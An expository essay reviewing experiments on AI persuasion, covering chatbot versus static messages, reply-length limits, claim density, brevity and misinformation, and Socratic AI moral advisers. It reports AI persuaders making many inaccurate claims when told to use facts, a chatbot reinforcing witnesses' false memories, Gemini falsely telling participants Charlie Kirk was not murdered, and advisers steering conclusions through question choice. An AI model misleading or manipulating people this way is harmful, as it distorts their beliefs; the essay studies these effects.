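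The remaining third can't be attributed to replying alone, because the conversations also contained more text and took more time. Most adults can read 200 words in about a minute. Someone who spent nine minutes reading the AI's arguments might have been persuaded just as much as someone who spent nine minutes chatting. A longer exchange also has room for more evidence, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. The overall difference may be enough for a political campaign choosing between a leaflet and a chatbot, but finding out whether the chance to answer back protects people requires a fairer comparison.

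### Longer messages and matched arguments

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, came closer to one. They recruited 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer. One group read a message that GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, had written for them, and another group chatted with the same model. In both cases the model had each person's age, education, health and other details. A third group read material by medical experts, and a control group read an unrelated story about a cat and a dog. The message was 642 words long, more than three times the length of the political messages, and everyone had to spend at least three minutes reading or chatting.

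Compared with the story, the conversation raised people's stated intention to take a stool test within a year by 13.8 points out of 100, and the message raised it by 12.9. For colonoscopy, the message raised intention by about one point more than the conversation did. Neither difference between the conversation and the message was statistically significant.

The three-minute rule set the same minimum time for both formats, but people spent longer with the chatbot, averaging 393 seconds, 180 more than with the message. The chatbot wrote 1,226 words. The conversation's advantage in time and text was smaller than in the political experiments, and it produced no measurable benefit. However, the trial was too small to show that the two formats work equally well. Its result for the stool test is compatible with anything from a 3-point advantage for the message to nearly a 5-point advantage for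 the chatbot, a range that includes the gains Hackenburg and colleagues found. Sehgal and colleagues also cite an earlier trial, by some of the same researchers, that matched the time spent on each format. It found that three minutes of conversation about a vaccine did no better than a public-health factsheet.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and one on how schools should handle controversial topics. GPT-4 argued against the opinion each person started with. Some people read a single message, either generic or tailored by the AI to their background. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the AI either argued directly or tried to draw out the person's own reasons for changing their mind. Opinions mostly moved by 2.5 to 4 points, and the conversations had no clear advantage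 over the single messages. Drawing out people's own reasons was often the least effective approach, and had no significant effect on opinions about immigration.

Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could have detected differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they would probably have noticed a gain of 3 points. But both formats persuaded people much less in these experiments than in the British ones. If a conversation is about 40 per cent more persuasive than a message, the gain would have been only 1 to 1.6 points, which the experiments could easily have missed. The conversations also lasted a few minutes at most.

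Another way to make the comparison fair is to give both groups the same arguments. In Walter (2025), *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, 277 Americans read a list of arguments about whether the country should admit fewer immigrants. Another 287 chatted with GPT-4o, which had the same list, and 283 chatted with human persuaders, who could also use the list and earned a dollar if they succeeded. The aim in every case was to move people closer to the middle of a seven-point scale. The readers moved the most, but the differences between the three groups could be due to chance.

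Walter's other experiment, with 811 people, was about American support for Ukraine. It compared a persuasive chatbot with one instructed to make people more confident in what they already thought. The persuasive chatbot moved people about 0.4 points closer to the middle of the scale, and some of this effect remained a month later. This is good evidence that the chatbot's arguments mattered, but because the experiment had no reading group, it does not show whether the chance to reply mattered too.

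Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, also used the same content in both formats. Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, they gave registered American voters an AI-written rebuttal of false rumours about the voting system, either as an article or through a chatbot. The participants then read real news articles that made the false claims. The article protected people against the rumours about as well as the chatbot did. The chatbot raised trust in the election somewhat more, but that difference may be due to chance, because only 624 of the 5,432 participants were in the article groups.

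Combining studies should help with small samples. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled twelve results from seven studies. Each result measures how much more or less persuasive an AI was than a human using the same format. This gap did not differ significantly between conversations and single messages (*p* = 0.525). However, if conversation made humans and AI systems more persuasive by the same amount, this method would show no difference.

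When Hölbling and colleagues also adjusted for the topic and the AI model, conversations were much more persuasive than single messages. They warn that this calculation may be fitting noise, since it estimates the effects of several factors from only twelve results. The factors are also very hard to separate, because all the results with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from single messages and all those with Anthropic's Claude came from conversations. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its messages were about health and its conversations were about politics.

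### Conspiracy theories about two shootings

Conversation had its clearest advantage in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). Costello, Rabb and colleagues recruited Americans in the days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants described in their own words what they thought had happened and gave their evidence. An AI system summarised each person's view, and the person rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. The analysis covers the 472 people in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second whose answers suggested at least some belief in a conspiracy.

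The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups:

- Half had a conversation of at least five rounds with Google's Gemini, which had instructions to talk them out of their theory using evidence. It took 6.9 minutes on average.
- A quarter read a list of 15 facts about the shooting, with news reports as sources.
- A quarter chatted with Gemini about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

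This is how much more the conversation changed people's views than the list did, in points out of 100:

| | After the Trump shooting | After the Kirk shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief in the person's own theory | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Fall in belief in a cover-up or conspiracy | 3.2 (may be chance) | 5.9 |
| Fall in belief in hidden factors | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| Rise in trust in the official explanation | −0.1 (may be chance) | 2.2 (may be chance) |

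The list lowered people's belief in their own theory by only about one point more than the chat about pets did, while the conversation lowered it by about seven. In the British experiments, by contrast, the written message produced most of the conversation's effect. One likely reason is that those messages made arguments, while the list only stated facts and left readers to work out what followed. So Costello and colleagues tested a conversation against an information sheet, not against a speech by the same persuader.

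More people also quit the conversation than the list. In the experiment run after the Trump shooting, 32 people left the conversation before the end, and nobody left the list. Some of them may have been the hardest to persuade, which would make the conversation look more effective than it was. Costello and colleagues counted everyone who left as unchanged, and the conversation still had the larger effect. With a stricter correction, the conversation's advantage over the list was uncertain in the Trump experiment but not in the Kirk one.

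### Length, topic and the person's own reasons

Differences in length explain only part of the pattern. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word text, but showed no clear advantage over a text that was longer or that contained the same arguments. However, a list of 15 facts with sources, which is not especially short, was also much less effective than conversation. Moreover, so little was known about the man who shot Trump that Gemini had few facts to add. It relied less on evidence than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more on urging caution, recommending credible sources and asking open questions. It still lowered belief by about as much as it did after the Kirk shooting, when more was known.

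The topic probably matters because some objections are easier to predict than others. A conversation may have little advantage over an article when the objections are predictable, just as an interactive proof gains nothing from predictable questions. Most people who oppose immigration have heard the same few arguments, which the AI can predict and answer in a good article. Theories about a recent shooting vary much more. Some people thought the attack on Trump was staged, and others thought Democrats had planned it. Evidence against one of these theories may do nothing to weaken the other, and a message written for everybody cannot address every variation.

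If this is right, conversation helps the persuader most when it lets the AI answer the person's own reasons. An earlier paper by Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), relied on this idea. The AI received each person's written reasons as the opening message and tried to refute them.

Two findings count against this explanation, though neither is decisive. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of the AI systems participants' written reasons before the conversation. Neither this nor more elaborate ways of tailoring the arguments added more than one point. But an AI without this information can still learn people's reasons from what they type, so having them in advance may not help much. In Walter's experiment on immigration, people felt that the AI chat dealt with their individual concerns better than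 the text did, yet they were not significantly more persuaded. After Walter allowed for how much people had learned and how far they trusted the source, those who felt this most strongly did not change their minds more. This is only a correlation, and people may mistake a polite reply for one that answers their concerns.

Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a third group. Everyone would first write down the reasons for their view. One group would then chat with the AI, another would read a generic text of the same length, and the third would read a text of that length that answered their reasons. If the third group changed their minds as much as the people who chatted, then what matters is having one's own reasons answered, not the back-and-forth. If the people who chatted changed their minds more, something about taking part in a conversation would be making them easier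 to persuade. They might pay more attention, or find it awkward to keep disagreeing with a patient chatbot.

### How much people said

The chance to object protects people only if they use it. Counts of how often people questioned or contradicted the AI are hard to find, because researchers have mostly studied what the AI said. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the AI's factual claims, and Costello and colleagues sorted its sentences by persuasive strategy.

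In the bowel cancer trial, participants wrote an average of 88 words over the whole conversation, and the chatbot wrote about 14 words for each of theirs. It encouraged people to say more about their situation in around 80 per cent of its turns and taught them something in 65 per cent. Participants seem to have spent much of their time answering the chatbot's questions and reading its explanations. They could ask their own questions, but had little room to do so in 88 words.

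So the AI, as the stronger arguer, could both make speeches and ask questions. Neither Socrates nor Protagoras could do both for long before someone complained. The weaker party could compare what the AI said with what they already knew, or ask where a claim came from, though the answer came from the same AI. They could also leave, as 32 people did in the Trump experiment. Leaving may be a more important protection outside experiments, where nobody is paying people to stay. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that long conversations full of information persuade best, but that it is unclear how many people would choose to sit through one.

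Socratic questioning uses short turns, and the person has to agree to each step before the next. In a free chat, a persuasive chatbot can send several paragraphs at a time, and the person can reply to whichever part interests them and continue without agreeing to anything. The chatbot that Linegar and colleagues used was a little closer to Socratic questioning, because it took one rumour at a time and asked for a reaction before moving on. But people could skip its questions, and it could continue without their agreement. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about what happens when every step has to be agreed, and better evidence about what happens when people can interrupt a series of short speeches.

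A change of attitude also does not show that anybody was misled. Bowel cancer screening is standard medical advice for people of the participants' age, and two clinicians who checked 100 of the AI's texts found them all accurate. Most of the people who became more willing to take the test probably ended up better informed. But Costello and colleagues note that the same kind of conversation can strengthen belief in well-known conspiracy theories. If these conversations persuade people of false claims as well as they do of true ones, they are steering people, even those who happen to end up with a true belief.

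Argyle and colleagues moved liberals in a conservative direction and conservatives in a liberal one on the same issues. Both groups may have ended up with a fairer view, since people who have mostly heard one side can reasonably become less sure of it when they hear a good case for the other. The result may look like steering too, because one AI argued successfully for opposite conclusions, but the average shift in opinion is the same whether people have weighed a new argument or merely given in to it.

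In 34 of the conversations after Kirk's death, Gemini wrongly told participants that nobody had murdered him. They could catch this mistake because the survey had just asked them about his assassination. They would have found it much harder to catch a false statement about a detail of the investigation, and they might not have thought to ask about it.

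## An AI persuader limited to short, slow messages

Protagoras's answer that led Socrates to ask for shorter ones is about 240 words long in English. In a recent set of experiments, AI systems trying to change people's political opinions averaged 294 words a reply and sent each reply almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the length and speed of a human writer, it lost about 30 per cent of its persuasive effect. This limit is close to what Socrates asked of Protagoras, except that nobody in the experiments had to agree to one step before going on to the next.

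*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, most people talked with an AI or a human, without knowing which, who argued for one of ten British policies, such as raising the state pension age or returning the Parthenon Marbles. The two sides took turns, and people could object or, after the second turn, leave. As in the earlier chatbot experiments, they could also compare a claim with what they already knew or question whoever had made it.

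The best human persuaders were elite debaters, including world championship competitors. They averaged 54 words a reply and took about 95 seconds over each. The AI beat them in the first experiment. For the second, the debaters received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at important moments, but they still finished about 4 points behind it.

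### How the limit worked

The second experiment also included an AI restricted to the debaters' pace, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. The delay was easy to impose because the software could hold each message back for a random time around the target. Length was harder to control because models often miss a requested word count, and some consistently write too much and others too little.

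The researchers therefore changed the instruction every day. If *E* is the target average, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already finished, the next day's instruction asked for this many words:

(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose a model has averaged 60 words halfway through the experiment, against a target of 51. The formula gives (51 − 30) / 0.5, so the model is asked for 42 words per reply, which would bring the final average back to 51. The replies in the experiment actually averaged 55 words. Because the limit applied to the average, a single reply could be much longer.

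The restricted AI moved people 4.2 points less than the unrestricted one and tied with the coached debaters. Those debaters were very persuasive, moving people 9.7 points further than a chat about a non-political subject did. The unrestricted AI's effect was about 14 points across the first two experiments, so the restrictions removed less than a third of it. In a conversation of six turns, the median, the restricted AI would have written about 330 words instead of about 1,760, a cut of about four fifths.

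Because the researchers changed length and speed together, the experiment does not show which mattered. A person who waits a minute and a half for a reply has time to think of an objection, but may also get bored. People enjoyed talking to the restricted AI less. To separate the two effects, researchers could test one AI that sends 55 words immediately and another that sends 294 words after a long pause.

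### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from how much information it could deliver. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect. After they controlled for claim density, there was no clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

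People's ratings of their conversation partners fit this account. The limit lowered ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well the partner understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was fell by only a little over half as much. The restricted AI also seemed more human to people.

The 89 per cent figure is less conclusive than it looks because it describes the averages of a fairly small number of groups, which differed in more than the number of claims. Nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make 12 or 37 claims while keeping everything else the same.

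Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 compared conversations with written messages, and also randomly gave the AI one of eight persuasive strategies. The most effective strategy, an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies such as telling stories or first drawing out the person's own views produced fewer claims. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

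At that rate, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the restricted AI's persuasive effect by about 7.5 points, but the effect fell by only 4.2. The difference may mean little, because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues. It may also mean that the first dozen claims persuade people more than the next two dozen.

### Whether the claims were true

In 2025 the instruction to use facts also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. These are the shares of their claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate:

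| Model | With the instruction to use facts | With other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Hackenburg and colleagues also picked out the conversations in which they expected the AI to be most persuasive. In these, the AI made 22 claims on average, and about 30 per cent were inaccurate, which is six or seven per conversation. The average conversation had fewer than six claims, accurate or inaccurate.

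The false claims do not seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its persuasiveness did not increase, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The models probably made false claims because they ran short of true ones when pushed to produce more facts. This is not inevitable, since some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

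People could barely tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. The correlation between persuaders' actual and perceived accuracy was 0.05, where 0 would mean that people could not tell at all. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and inaccurate claims were just as likely to leave people feeling that they had learned a lot.

A limit on length therefore probably weakens an honest persuader as much as a dishonest one. It would have hurt an AI arguing for a false conclusion more if people had rejected most false claims, because the AI would then have needed to make many claims to succeed. As it is, the limit makes people harder to persuade of anything. This is useful to someone who expects to hear mostly falsehoods, but it also makes a patient less likely to believe a good doctor.

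### Why more claims might persuade

The obvious explanation is that people heard more reasons. Someone who hears five good arguments for raising the pension age ought to be more persuaded than someone who hears two. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, regards earlier results of this kind as good news, because they suggest that people change their minds because of evidence and argument. He is right that responding to evidence is better than being open to flattery, but it improves people's opinions only if the evidence is mostly true, and the people in these experiments could hardly tell whether it was.

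A second possibility is that most of the effect on each person comes from one claim, which a longer conversation is more likely to include. One person may oppose a higher pension age because of builders with bad backs, and another because of unemployment among the young. If each claim has a 10 per cent chance of answering the objection that matters to a particular person, 12 claims have a 72 per cent chance of including at least one that does, and 37 claims have a 98 per cent chance. On these invented numbers, the restricted AI would keep about 73 per cent of its effect, which is close to what happened. But an AI that used its best arguments first would show much the same pattern.

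People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of their strength, without weighing each one. The ratings can't rule this out, because someone impressed by quantity would also say the arguments were strong and that they had learned a lot. Researchers could test this by giving one group 12 good claims and another group the same 12 plus 25 weak ones. If the second group were more persuaded, the number of claims would be part of the reason.

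The explanation closest to Socrates' complaint is that long, fast replies leave people less chance to object. People had time to think, since a conversation ended only if someone was inactive for four minutes. But the unrestricted AI made about six claims a turn, and the restricted AI about two. Someone who disputes one claim a turn answers half of the restricted AI's reply but leaves five of the unrestricted AI's claims unanswered, and its next reply adds six more. Cicero's comparison of an unbroken speech to a stream in flood applies here even though the listener is allowed to speak.

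There is some evidence against the idea that the AI won by leaving people no time to object. Psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner. If that was how the AI won, its effect should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders, whose messages were shorter and slower. In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, so the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as they had.

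However, the follow-up survey is a poor test of how people were persuaded. The researchers had not planned it in advance, and if the coached debaters had also kept about 15 per cent of their effect, only 1.5 points would have remained, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The survey is better evidence of how much a single conversation matters. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, so most of the change seems to disappear within weeks or months unless something renews it.

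### What short answers leave out

If both versions of the AI had six turns, the unrestricted one made a claim about every 48 words and the restricted one about every 28. The restricted version therefore cut its claims proportionally less than the rest of its text. Some of the text it cut was probably padding, but some may have been explanations and qualifications that would have helped people judge the claims.

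*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a small pilot study in which two models were told to answer only from reference material. They mostly obeyed, but sometimes overstated the material, often by reducing it to a yes or no. Material saying that many job sites prohibit bots became "No", and "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". One model acting as judge found an unsupported addition in 2 per cent of one model's answers on points that the material covered, and in 8 per cent of the other's. A stronger judge found 17 and 19 per cent. Euthydemus had to forbid Socrates to qualify his answers, but these models dropped qualifications without being told to. A reader who never saw the original would have no reason to ask about the missing "many" or "most".

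A short answer also leaves little room to correct a false assumption in the question. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, asked 17 models questions, some of them based on satire and misinformation. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a far-right party, won the elections. A model should answer that there is no such plan, but one told to answer in a few words may just name a country. When told to be brief, 11 of the 17 models became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20 per cent. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave out the nuance or justification needed to reject a false claim.

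Those models are now old. Giskard (2025), the company that runs the test, reported in December 2025 that the newest flagship models were no more factual than their predecessors from 18 months earlier. This makes it less likely that the problem had disappeared by then, but it does not show how much accuracy the models of late 2026 lose when they have to be brief.

People may also find it harder to catch a mistake in a very short answer. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 people judged whether an AI had answered reasoning questions correctly. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers had given some of them a wrong conclusion while leaving the reasoning intact. People caught an estimated 25 per cent of the mistakes in the shortest third of answers, 54 per cent in the middle third and 31 per cent in the longest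 third. A 55-word reply would probably have fallen in the shortest third. One plausible reason for the pattern is that a fuller explanation helps a reader notice that the conclusion does not follow, until the explanation becomes too long to read carefully.

But only seven answers were wrong, two or three at each length, so one unusually hard question could have produced much of the difference. The result is a reason to doubt that shorter messages are always easier to check, but it is not good evidence for any particular length.

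Some research favours short answers. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that 94.5 per cent of the statements in a model's 100-word biographies were accurate, compared with 90.5 per cent at about 500 words. The longer biographies contained more true statements, but also several times as many false ones. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) found that requiring large models to be brief raised their accuracy by 26 percentage points, apparently because answering at length had led them into errors.

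Hakim's gain is real but easy to overstate, because the test used only 115 of 1,485 questions. These were chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones, which left unusual room for improvement. Brevity did not help the large models catch up on reading comprehension, where they had to combine information from several sentences. They also did worse when they had to give only the answer than when they could write a brief explanation.

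These findings measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A short answer contains fewer statements that could be false, but it may omit what the reader needed. *BenchOverflow* (2026) found that reminding models to be concise turned some fully correct answers into partly correct ones, mainly because the models cut supporting detail. Such omissions hardly count against an answer if it is graded only on whether each statement in it is true.

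Someone also has to decide which arguments to leave out of a short answer to a contested question. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) tested eight models on 28 such questions, including whether to abolish capital punishment, with word limits ranging from 50 to 1,000. The researchers compared each answer with a professional debater's list of the main arguments on both sides. Even at 1,000 words, no model included more than 58 per cent of the arguments, and tighter limits left room for fewer. All eight models gave more prominence to socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments, even after the researchers allowed for a slight imbalance in the list.

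Long answers had this slant too, so a word limit does not create it. But a long answer is more likely to mention the argument that would have changed a reader's mind, even if only in one sentence at the end. A 50-word answer may give one or two arguments, all true, and the reader has to ask for the others without knowing what they are.

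## AI advisers that ask the questions

People who don't know what a short answer leaves out can't ask for it, but an AI adviser could ask the questions instead. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) propose an AI that questions people about their moral problems and leaves the decision to them. The AI questioner would be the stronger arguer, as Socrates was with Polus, because it would know more than the user and make fewer mistakes in logic. Early experiments suggest that an AI's questions can help people notice bad reasoning, but that misleading ones can give them false memories.

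### Questions instead of verdicts

Lara and Deckers reject two other kinds of moral adviser. One would make people's moral decisions for them. The other would ask a user to rank her values and then recommend whatever best fits the ranking. She could always refuse the recommendation, but she would not have to understand how it followed from her values, and she would have little reason to question the values themselves. If the machine stopped working, she might decide no better than she did before using it.

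Their own adviser gives the user the first and last word. She proposes an answer to a moral problem, the AI asks about its weaknesses, and she defends the answer or changes it. The AI would have six jobs:

- It checks her factual claims.
- It points out words that she uses vaguely or in more than one sense.
- It looks for errors of logic, such as judging one action by everyone's happiness and another by a principle that ignores happiness.
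- It tells her what the main ethical theories say, and warns her when her view is far from common sense or the law.
- It uses sensors to notice when she is too tired or hungry to decide well.
- It suggests how to carry out her decision.

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, calls this adviser SocrAI and argues that it respects autonomy. For him, a person is autonomous if she acts on values she has thought about and accepts as her own. A drug that made her kinder would bypass her reasoning, whereas SocrAI would work through it. In time, she should learn to manage without the AI. SocrAI would have standards for reasoning well but no moral doctrine to teach. Lara's model is the Socrates of the *Theaetetus*, who calls himself a midwife to other people's ideas. He contrasts this with dialogues in which Socrates claims ignorance but relies on his own doctrine.

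In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai defend the proposal by distinguishing between trusting somebody and seeing for oneself. If a friend tells Sonja it is raining, she has to take his word for it, but if he points at the window, she can look. They want moral advisers to help people see for themselves why something is right or wrong, because someone who understands why it is wrong to steal from a friend can deal with cases nobody has told her about.

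This is a good reason to prefer questions to verdicts given without reasons. But an adviser who asks questions also chooses what to draw attention to. If Sonja's friend points at a puddle left by last night's rain, Sonja will see the puddle for herself and may still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Questions that contain an opinion

Some of the questions that Lara and Deckers suggest are open, such as "What makes you think that?" Others make a claim in the form of a question. "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" implies that the user is wrong, and she accepts this whether she answers yes or no. To disagree, she has to reject the question itself, which is harder than disagreeing with a plain statement.

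Landes, Voinea and Uszkai concede that a pointed question can convey a judgment, as when an adviser asks "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" But they argue that the user's attitude matters as much as the wording. An adviser can even make assertions, as long as she treats them as something to think about and not as instructions.

Another of their examples shows how difficult this is. A colleague who is always joking asks Sonja, a biologist, whether she ran the right statistical tests, and she laughs. When an expert in statistics asks the same thing, she has good reason to check, because he would be less likely to ask if nothing were wrong. She can then look for the mistake in her own results. But someone who thinks an AI reasons better than they do may take its question about a moral problem as a sign that their answer is wrong, and change the answer without finding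 a fault in it.

Lara also lets SocrAI learn from experience which ways of questioning work best. He sees no problem if it learns to follow a user's argument to the end without pointing out her mistakes. Socrates often did this, and Aristotle advised questioners to hide where their questions were leading. The user may well remember the lesson better. But the AI would be letting her build on a mistake it had already detected, and she could not tell whether this was for her benefit.

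Lara's main reply to the worry about hidden guidance is that SocrAI would enforce only standards that people of any moral view can accept. It would ask users to be consistent, use words precisely and get their facts right. He replies similarly to the objection that an adviser without moral commitments would train people to argue for anything, like sophists. He says many moral positions fail these tests, though several incompatible ones will pass.

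Lara also recommends that SocrAI not look like a person or an animal, because people become attached to machines that do, and that it not imitate the user's emotions. He says the user should be able to pause at any time and ask where a piece of information comes from and why she should trust the source. In the earlier paper, he and Deckers suggested that people would trust an assistant more if its personality resembled their own. He now thinks this would make users easier to manipulate.

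These precautions would help against false information and emotional pressure, but would do less about the AI's choice of questions. A user who asks for a source can find out whether a fact is true, but not why the AI mentioned that fact and left out another. The models that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested favoured some political arguments over others, and a model that does this in its answers will probably also favour questions that lead to those arguments.

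### Two fair sets of questions

The following example is constructed. Ruth's father is 81 and has had two near misses in his car this year. He does not want to stop driving, and she is wondering whether to report him to the licensing authority. One adviser asks her these questions:

1. If a stranger had two near misses on your street, would you want somebody to report him? Yes.
2. Are the people on the street any safer because the driver is your father? No.
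3. Then shouldn't you do what you would want a stranger's daughter to do, and report him? I suppose I should.

Another adviser starts somewhere else:

1. How did you find out about the near misses? He told me.
2. Would he have told you if he had expected you to report him? Probably not.
3. If he stops telling you such things, will it be harder to persuade him to give up driving? Much harder.
4. Then isn't it better to keep his trust, and not report him? I suppose it is.

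Ruth answers honestly in both conversations, and only her two conclusions conflict. An adviser that checked only for false facts, vague words and contradictions would find little wrong with either conversation. Adeimantus complained of many small errors, but Ruth's earlier answers need not contain any. The trouble comes in the last step, where the first adviser ignores what Ruth would lose by reporting her father, and the second ignores the people he might hit before she persuades him to stop. Each last step seems natural because the earlier questions have kept her attention on one side of the problem.

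At least one conclusion must be wrong, so a method that can reach either is steering, even if the adviser means well. Lara's partial answer is that the assistant should present the widest possible range of defensible views. An adviser that asked Ruth all seven questions would serve her much better, but she could not easily tell whether it had covered every important consideration, and the last questions might still influence her most.

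Letting the user answer first also creates a problem, because an adviser that challenged only that answer could talk people out of whatever they thought, even when they were right. The obvious way to test Ruth's answer is to ask the first set of questions if she begins by saying that she will not report her father, and the second set if she says that she will. The adviser should test the opposite answer just as hard. Ruth can request this, without knowing any ethics, by asking what the adviser would have said if she had given the other answer.

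Researchers could measure how much the order of an AI adviser's questions steers people by giving many people the same problem and randomly varying which questions come first. If the adviser were neutral, people's conclusions would not depend much on the order.

Lara's later work suggests a different standard, this time for nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that influence people without removing any of their options. In *Socratic nudges, virtual moral assistants and the problem of autonomy*, Lara Sánchez and Rodríguez-López ask how far a moral assistant may use them. As Landes, Voinea and Uszkai describe the proposal, one could judge such nudges by whether they help the user produce arguments. This standard would rule out an adviser that discouraged people from thinking. It might not rule out either of Ruth's advisers, since she could produce several good arguments after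 each conversation, though most of them supported one side.

### Helpful questions and misleading ones

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested whether questions from an AI help people reason. They asked 204 people to judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some got no help, some got an AI's explanation, and some got the relevant information as a question. Those who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than either of the other groups.

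The experiment gives Lara and Deckers' proposal some support, since questions helped people more than explanations did. But the AI was always correct. Asking about a possible weak point in an argument helps people only if the weak point is really there. The experiment does not show how many people would have rejected a sound argument if the AI had asked a question that cast doubt on it.

For a 2024 paper on AI and false memories in witness interviews, Samantha Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crime. Most of them then answered questions about it, five of which were meant to mislead. A question about the colour of the getaway car, for example, would imply that there was one. Some people answered in a written survey, some answered a chatbot that followed a script, and some answered a chatbot that wrote its own replies. A control group answered none of these questions.

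People who talked to the chatbot that wrote its own replies formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the survey. The chatbot misled them in about 36 per cent of their answers to the misleading questions. A week later they had about as many false memories as before, and were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own.

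The misleading questions caused some of the false memories by themselves, since people also formed them after the survey. The chatbot probably caused more because it agreed with people's mistaken answers and elaborated on them. A Socratic adviser is supposed to challenge answers, so it should be less likely to do this. However, Lara admits that people will often dislike being challenged, and a company that wants to keep its users has a reason to make its adviser more agreeable.

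The two experiments differ in what people could check. Someone judging an argument has all of it in front of her and can go back to the step the AI asked about. The witnesses had only their memories, which the questions were changing. A person with a moral problem is somewhere in between, because she can re-examine a principle as often as she likes but may have to rely on memory for what her father said about his driving and how he said it.

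Both are early results from single experiments with about 200 people each, and neither tested a long conversation about a moral decision.

### Deferring to moral advice

Lara and Deckers worry that people who receive verdicts will follow them without thinking. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) provides some evidence for this from three experiments in Britain. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online.

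In the third experiment, 663 people rated on a 100-point scale what the person in a dilemma should do. They then asked an AI about other problems and received its advice on the original dilemma. The AI always recommended the selfish option. One group got four sentences with plausible reasons, another got the recommendation followed by a restatement of the facts, and a third got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

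Advice with plausible reasons and advice with no reasons moved people towards the selfish option by 8 points on average, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Advice with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it, without weighing the reasons.

The evidence for deference is good, but the reasons may also have mattered. The reported averages imply that advice with plausible reasons moved people by about 10 points and advice without them by about 7. That gap could be real or due to chance.

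The other two experiments suggest that distrust does little to protect people from an adviser's influence. In one, 490 people first asked an AI for help with everyday problems, and researchers had instructed the AI to give half of them useless advice. For example, it recommended daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates were not doing their share. People rated this AI as much less trustworthy, but its later advice on a moral dilemma influenced them about as much as the same advice from the helpful AI. In the other experiment, 189 people read advice that supposedly came from either ChatGPT or a human philosopher. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the label had no clear effect on their judgments. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, similarly found that people trusted human advisers more but still moved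 towards the AI's advice.

None of these advisers questioned people about the dilemma, so the experiments are better evidence against giving verdicts than for asking questions. Questions might help by making people give reasons they would otherwise skip. But people might guess which answer the AI prefers and defer to it. For example, if an adviser asks Ruth whether people are any safer because the driver is her father, she can probably tell what it thinks.

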